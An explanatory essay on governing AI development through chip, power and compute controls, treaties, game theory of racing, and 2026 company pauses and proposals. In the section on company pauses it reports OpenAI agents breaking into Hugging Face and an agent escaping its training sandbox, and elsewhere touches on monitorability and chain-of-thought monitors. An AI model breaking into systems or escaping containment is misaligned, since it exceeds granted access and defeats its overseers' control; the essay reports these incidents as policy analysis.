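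The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. It then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992, after a senior scientist defected and described the programme to the British.

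Governments recognised the danger of biological weapons and agreed to ban them, but the treaty gave them no inspectors. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so a hidden weapons programme can look like ordinary medicine. AI poses a similar problem because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing. Training a frontier model is harder to hide than a fermenter because it needs a very large building and a lot of electricity, but hiding a copy of a finished model is much easier than hiding the training.

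The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work worldwide, from uranium mining onwards. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it didn't trust an authority that it expected the United States and its allies to dominate. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, although the CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date.

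After Hiroshima, the danger of nuclear weapons was widely known, and inspectors might have been able to control the few places that produced uranium, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who would disarm first. Rival AI powers face a similar problem in agreeing on who would stop first. Agreement could be easier for them because an AI that people can't control would also endanger the country that built it, whereas each nuclear power could feel safer by having a bomb. That shared danger gives rivals a reason to hold back, provided that both believe it is real.

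**Limits on human germline editing.** Editing the genes of a human embryo changes every cell of the future child and can affect that child's descendants. At a summit in 2015, leading scientists said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Many countries had already banned the practice. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

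The limits failed to prevent the first case because hardly anyone outside He's circle knew what he was doing, and some scientists who did know kept quiet. The limits then worked better, and nobody openly repeated the experiment in the following six years. Demand was low, partly because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos tested instead. Commercial interest has since grown, and in 2025 an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The harm from a violation was limited to a few children, whereas a single group that broke a ban on superintelligence could endanger everyone, so a ban that works almost every time might not be good enough.

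## Controlling the chips, power and knowledge that AI needs

A ban on superintelligence would be easier to enforce if building superintelligence required something that governments could find, count and withhold. Chips are the best candidate, because companies need tens of thousands of specialised ones to train a frontier model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the case for governing AI through computing power, or compute. AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are harder to control. Anyone who has a dataset or a research paper can easily copy it, and civil liberties rightly limit what governments can do to people. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and two people can't use the same computing power at once.

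Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why controlling chips is a good way to control AI development. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect from their size and power use. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one is. Very few companies make them. When the paper came out, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and TSMC relied on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands made.

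Controlling chips also lets a government act before a dangerous model exists. Copies of a finished model are much easier to hide than chips, so Sastry and colleagues doubt that rules about how people use AI would be enough. But finding a data centre is only the first step, because most run ordinary work alongside AI.

### Export controls

The main example of a government withholding AI chips is the US restriction on selling the best ones to China, which began in October 2022. The policy has varied since then. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip now two generations behind its best. The conditions, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), limited sales of each product in China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

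By May, US officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the three months to 25 October, but later stopped without giving a reason. The Chinese government was also restricting the trade, because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

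Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that these rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). In November the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule to limit such renting (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Data centres that share work count together towards this limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

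The unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit is therefore:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The rule took effect on 19 November, but its legal basis is uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously told companies that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had pushed for a new law giving it authority over such rentals.

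Congress may soon go further. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence package, which still had to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would press allies to restrict China's access to the machines it needs to make its own chips.

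Smuggling weakens the existing controls. The office of Senator Mike Rounds said that reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study of the published weights of leading Chinese models, which found numerical patterns suggesting that the developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The patterns can't show whether the developers used chips smuggled into China or rented chips elsewhere.

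Even perfect export controls would mostly change who gets the chips. The January conditions required sellers to show that exports to China wouldn't reduce supplies for American customers. Such controls may slow Chinese developers, but they leave American companies free to build as fast as they can, and an AI takeover would be no less harmful if it began in California. The controls matter more because they could help a government slow AI everywhere. That would require licences, customs checks and lists of who owns which chips, all of which the United States is now building for another purpose.

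### Reporting and licensing large training runs

Governments also use compute to decide which models to regulate. Anyone who knows what chips a developer used, and for how long, can estimate the total:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of full speed achieved × seconds

For 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, this is:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

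The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. The training run in the example would fall under the European law but not the Californian one, and neither law requires developers to get permission before training a model.

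In 2023, US President Biden signed an order requiring companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a federal minimum for safeguards, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that a redraft would require disclosures and audits when AI systems do much of the work of building new models. The redraft had not moved past the draft stage at the start of December.

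### What chips can report about themselves

Until recently, nobody could check where a chip was without visiting it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install a program called Fleet Intelligence. Each chip carries a digital certificate from the factory, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*. The program collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to Nvidia.

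Network delay can show where a chip isn't. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a chip a question and gets a signed reply after t milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so:

distance ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

A reply after 5 milliseconds means that the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore, and therefore not in China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a busy network can also delay a reply from a nearby chip.

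Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for companies that refuse to use it. US officials had approved almost nine times as many chips for Chinese buyers alone. A more basic problem is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes.

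Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to build limits into the hardware. One would restrict how fast chips exchange data with each other, so that nobody could link thousands of them into a machine for training large models. Another would block large training runs unless several parties approved them. These are still proposals, and owners who keep their chips in locked buildings would have plenty of time to tamper with the chips.

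### Electricity and building permits

A data centre needs planning permission and a power supply, which gives local governments unusual influence over AI. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first US state to halt large new data centres. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the one-year pause covers sites using 50 megawatts or more. Oregon's governor has since asked regulators to pause permits, and by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

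These pauses are mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution. Fear of AI plays a larger part in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, which would stop new data centres nationwide until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. Congress hasn't passed the bill. Local pauses may not last, since developers have challenged them in court and several places have withdrawn or replaced theirs, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

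A pause on building data centres in one state mainly moves construction elsewhere. *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at 205 megawatts in New York and 17,378 in Virginia. Developers plan to add 9,797 megawatts in New York, but ten times as much in Texas. A nationwide pause would be harder to avoid, though companies could still build abroad and would keep their existing data centres.

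A limit based on electricity is also a poor limit on AI. Suppose an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A data centre just under New York's 50-megawatt limit could then run about 35,000 of them. At 40% of full speed, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 weeks. New York could therefore enforce its pause perfectly and still allow a new data centre large enough to train a model that California's law covers.

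### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, has combined several of these controls in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval. No such treaty exists, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for one doesn't exist yet.

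The ban would be strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the proposal's estimate, so training a similar model would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored buildings. Outside those buildings, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²². Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could therefore train a model that should have been monitored, but couldn't easily train a banned one.

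Inspectors would at first need physical access to the monitored chips, because the technology for checking their use remotely is immature. They would also search for chips that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues argue that a hidden cluster of these older chips would be just as dangerous even if new chips soon far outnumbered them.

### Restricting research

The draft treaty would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable, because a limit on computing power will eventually stop working if developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. Scher and colleagues regret this and say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think a ban could be enforced through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

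Secrecy about research has worked before, for a while. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too.

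An algorithm is harder to contain than a reactor, because people can use it as soon as they have read it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. No law in the United States or the European Union now stops a researcher from publishing a better way to train a model, though companies keep many of their methods secret to protect their profits. The November rule on rented chips also loosened American policy by removing an export control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), although officials had never enforced that control.

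### How efficiency wears away a fixed cap

Suppose governments agree today to cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP. If researchers make training g times more efficient each year, then after t years the compute needed to match today's best permitted model is:

10²⁶ / gᵗ

Scher and colleagues put the historical rate at about 3 times a year. They rely on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which gave a range equivalent to roughly 1.8 to 5.3 times, so 6 times a year is a little above that range. The table shows the compute needed at each rate and how long 750 H100s would take to supply it at 40% of full speed. That is about the most chips a Chinese company can rent from one data centre under the November rule without a licence.

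| Years after the cap | FLOP needed at 3 times a year | Time on 750 H100s | FLOP needed at 6 times a year | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 11 years | 10²⁶ | 11 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 21 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 14 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 21 weeks | 4.6 × 10²³ | 18 days |

After three years, someone could match today's best permitted model with a twenty-seventh of the compute at the slower rate, and less than a two-hundredth at the faster one. Developers who obeyed the cap would also keep improving their models, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would by then achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP today at the slower rate, or 2.2 × 10²⁸ at the faster one. A fixed cap therefore slows the growth of AI's abilities but doesn't stop it.

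Governments could hold the permitted capability steady by cutting the cap by two thirds every year, or by five sixths at the faster rate, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

The table may exaggerate the problem, because researchers test new methods on large numbers of chips, and a cap would limit them to smaller experiments. Some improvements also help large models much more than small ones. But progress can come in jumps. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design that most language models now use, in a single 2017 paper. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this design cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7. That is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

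More efficient training also makes smuggled chips more useful. At the price Scher and colleagues give, $100 million would buy about 3,200 H100s. These would take two and a half years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too slow to be of much use in a race. Three years into the cap, at the slower rate of efficiency improvement, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about five weeks.

### Ways round a cap on training

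Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, let people skip most of the training. Training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the cap in the example. Anyone can train either model further with far less computing power than its makers used, and someone who steals a closed model's weights can do the same with that model. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Leading Chinese developers often publish their weights, so if that gap still holds, a government that acts after seeing something dangerous in a frontier model may have only months before people can download an equally capable one.

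Developers can also spread training over many sites, which makes it harder to detect. Normally the chips have to exchange results after every small adjustment to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, every exchange involves 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit connection. If each site makes 500 adjustments between exchanges, the average delay falls to about a third of a second per adjustment. This allows the sites to be on different continents, though the model may learn a little less well.

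In 2024 Prime Intellect used a method of this kind to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That is 6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, six times the level at which the draft treaty would start monitoring. Each machine had eight H100s, half the number that the treaty would let people keep unmonitored. Nobody has publicly trained a frontier model this way, and doing so secretly would take thousands of such machines. The November rule partly addresses this tactic by adding up the chips in linked data centres.

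The hardest gap to close is in limits on the computing power that people use to run models. Many recent models give better answers when they write out a long chain of reasoning first, so a developer who has reached the training cap can still improve results by using more computing power on each question. A million tokens of reasoning from a model with 100 billion weights takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft treaty allows for a whole training run is enough for five million chains of reasoning of that length, none of which would count as training.

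The two uses are also hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes to generating attempts for a program to grade, which looks from outside like answering customers. Developers can also save a model's best answers and train the next model on them. Regulators would have to decide which of this computation counts towards a cap and find a way to check it on chips that also serve millions of ordinary users.

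A cap on training would not stop people from running a dangerous model that had already been trained. Scher and colleagues want governments to halt training before anyone produces such a model, because controlling how people run AI would take much more invasive measures. Buterin's emergency brake is one such measure. A 99% cut in computing power would reduce the 80,000 running copies in the earlier estimate to about 800, but hospitals and banks would also lose 99% of the computing power available to them.

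## Whether companies and governments can agree to slow down

Either a government would have to be able to impose cuts that deep on everyone, or rivals would have to be willing to accept them together. By late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that AI companies should go more slowly, while their companies kept releasing more capable models. The two leaders could have been sincere, because a company that wants everyone to slow down may still lose ground to its rivals if it slows down first.

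### Two versions of the race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose to slow down or race, and each gets a score that depends on both choices. If both slow down, both score 3, because they get safer AI and neither falls behind. If both race, both score 1. If only one races, it wins the market and scores 4, and the other scores 0. In each cell of the table, A's score comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
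|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows down, company A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and score 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to slow down don't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain that the other will keep its own.

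Now suppose that racing is also dangerous for the company that races, because an AI that people can't control would harm its makers too. Racing alone then scores only 2:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by slowing down if B slows down, but should still race if B races. This situation is called a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any one could leave to chase a hare. Neither company would want to be the first to abandon a shared slowdown, but neither would want to start one alone.

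The choice therefore depends on trust. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, A expects 3p from slowing and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from racing. Slowing is better when p is more than half. Trust is harder to achieve in a larger group. If a slowdown works only when everyone joins, and a company has five rivals that are each 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all five will is only 33% (0.8⁵). The company should slow down only if each rival is at least about 87% likely to do so.

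Inspection and punishment can make slowing worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Racing there always gains a company exactly 1 point, so it stops paying when:

chance of getting caught × penalty > 1

If inspectors catch half of all violators, the penalty has to be worth more than 2 points.

Companies could also punish cheating by going back to racing themselves. Suppose they choose every quarter whether to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, a secret racer gains 1 point a quarter until its rival finds out, and then loses 2 points a quarter because both are racing. If discovery takes two quarters, cheating leaves a company better off once fewer than three quarters remain before someone wins. A company that expects its rival to cheat at that point has a reason to cheat even earlier. An agreement enforced this way would be weakest just before superintelligence arrives, when people would need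 it most.

Whether real companies face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on what their leaders believe. A leader who thinks an AI takeover is science fiction will rate a payoff as 4 where a worried rival rates it as 2. If only one side is worried, the other will race regardless, and the worried side then does better by racing too.

### What companies did in 2026

AI companies first approached the problem by making conditional promises, which *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes as if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place, and will delay the model if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must ensure customers can't easily get that help from it. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI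 and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind.

A promise like this is easy to make because it requires little of a company until a model reaches the threshold, and the company can change it later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. We would expect this from either table, since a company that slows down alone scores 0 in both.

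Some of the pressure to slow down came from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies, who published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes them as saying that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports 1,134 signatures. The signatories asked for the option to slow down, which people can support even if they disagree about when to use it. Employees would also be well placed to notice if their company secretly broke an agreement.

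OpenAI paused work twice that summer and autumn. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in August. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, an AI agent escaped from its training sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models.

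These pauses are weak evidence that companies will hold back for each other's sake. OpenAI had just lost control of its own software, and even a company that cared only about winning might stop to fix that. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they have to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Their complaint fits the stag hunt, in which a company that can't see what its rivals are doing has good reason to race.

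Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. One of his reasons was the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would first let in "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly an employee's access, to check that it does what it claims. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

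Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Both companies promised to admit evaluators, which could give each some of the information about its rivals that a stag hunt requires. The rest of the plan is harder because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the evaluators have had less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

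On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. This makes the delay better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic is using the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers and researchers to safety and similar work, and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue.

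Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it can use it for safety and security research if it judges the model safe to use internally. The wait is meant to give people time to study each new model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

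Amodei called even a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had recently examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, Anthropic would lose about as much progress from a six-week delay now as it would have lost from a twelve-week delay then.

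The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one day and the same essay contained other news, including that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. But the rise does count against the idea that shareholders will always force a company to race.

No general slowdown followed Amodei's September appeal. Anthropic itself released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a site hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. So far, companies have shown that they will accept delays of a few weeks that they can end whenever they like, but none has given up a lead in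 return for a promise from a rival.

### Two proposals from 30 November

The Altman and Brockman essay came out on the same day that Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Both proposals would stop a company from moving ahead until its safeguards were good enough, but Amodei is much more specific about who would stop the company.

He proposes five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

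- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test and audit the models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk were unacceptable.
- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
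- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The government could block models that reached certain levels of ability without matching safety and security.

The waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Even if an AI could do a year's research in a day, a 90-day wait would allow at most four rounds of improvement a year. Anthropic's 14-day version would allow up to 26. But the rule would need a precise definition of "much more capable", or a company could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones.

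Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore want limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

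| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Lawmakers and a government agency | Society, through standards that companies share |
| Who checks | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | They don't say |
| What happens to a violator | The government blocks the model, and courts can still award damages | They don't say |
| Where the first limit falls | He doesn't say | They don't say |

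Amodei's plan would change companies' incentives to race, because a company that cheated could lose the right to train or sell its model. Altman and Brockman's proposal would help companies coordinate if they already want to slow down together, but it would not stop a company that still prefers to race alone. Their commitment never to build superintelligence if that would mean giving up human control is also hard to test, since OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether it was about to lose control.

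Amodei's plan has gaps too. Zvi thinks a company could satisfy the demand for risk assessments without revealing much. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. He also asks how anyone would make companies act on test results, because the major companies already test their models and decide for themselves how to respond. Business Standard points out that there is no agreed method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor, so an agency with the power to block such training would have to work out when to do so.

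### Perplexity as a yardstick

An agreement to stop at a threshold needs a way to tell when a company has reached it. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed doing this by comparing models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

Training, as described earlier, reduces an error of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Averaging that error over N tokens gives the loss L, and perplexity follows from it:

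L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^L

For example, if a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. OpenAI reports the loss, which it also calls log-perplexity.

By Pachocki's figures, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability (e^−L) of 37%, and the later model gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a limit and not cross it until they have, for example, something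 better than today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

A limit on perplexity would hold up better than a cap on training compute as training becomes more efficient, because it applies to the trained model rather than the compute used to train it. Pachocki helped OpenAI's competitors see where the company stood by publishing the scores. But they can't verify the numbers, because he measured them on OpenAI's private codebase.

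Pachocki concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare because the companies use different data. Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. The first splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 200, so their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, and only the first is under a limit of 0.9. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

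A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only the results of pretraining. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that time, training after pretraining turned chatbots into systems that could reason through long problems. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

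People could also misjudge from these numbers how much is left to gain. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error, though the loss itself would fall by only about a tenth. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models near that floor.

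Companies normally want a low perplexity score, but under a limit they would want their most capable models to seem worse than they were. A company might manage this by training on less of the kind of text that inspectors used for the test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief says companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity could be useful as one warning sign among several, which is roughly how Pachocki presents it, but a treaty or law that relied on it alone would be easy to get around.

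### Which laws and talks are binding

The strongest general law in force is the European Union's AI Act. It requires developers of models it classes as posing systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, test the models against deliberate attack, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act doesn't limit how fast a company may improve its models, and a company could train a model elsewhere and not sell it in Europe.

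New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53. Both require large developers to report serious incidents. These laws are binding, but the penalties are small compared with the rewards for racing. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November. Neither law lets the state stop a company from training a model.

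The US government can act much more forcefully when it wants to. The June essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, recounts how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced the company to disable both. The interruption didn't last, and Anthropic has since released newer versions. But the episode suggests that a government can force a company to switch off a frontier model under existing law, at least when it sees a threat to national security.

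At the end of September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press called the accord an agreement to "self-police". Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment. An accord like this can still give companies a justification for talking to each other. Altman said that it committed companies to establish safety standards, and he hoped a discussion of perplexity could contribute to them.

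The United States and China have no agreement to slow AI down. In September they announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and they planned another exchange by November, according to Axios and Reuters. Neither arrangement limits what either country may build. The incident channel could still help, because a government that hears about its rival's accidents has more reason to believe that racing is dangerous for everyone. If both governments believe this, each prefers to slow down as long as the other does, which makes their situation a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

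Congress could pass a stronger law. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright, and Casar called for the ban again in response to Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. At the beginning of December, no law anywhere limited how fast AI could improve itself.

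People also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei thinks it should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for any harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Zvi agrees on both points. This matters for a slowdown because a weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave companies with fewer constraints than they have now.

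### Objections to slowing down

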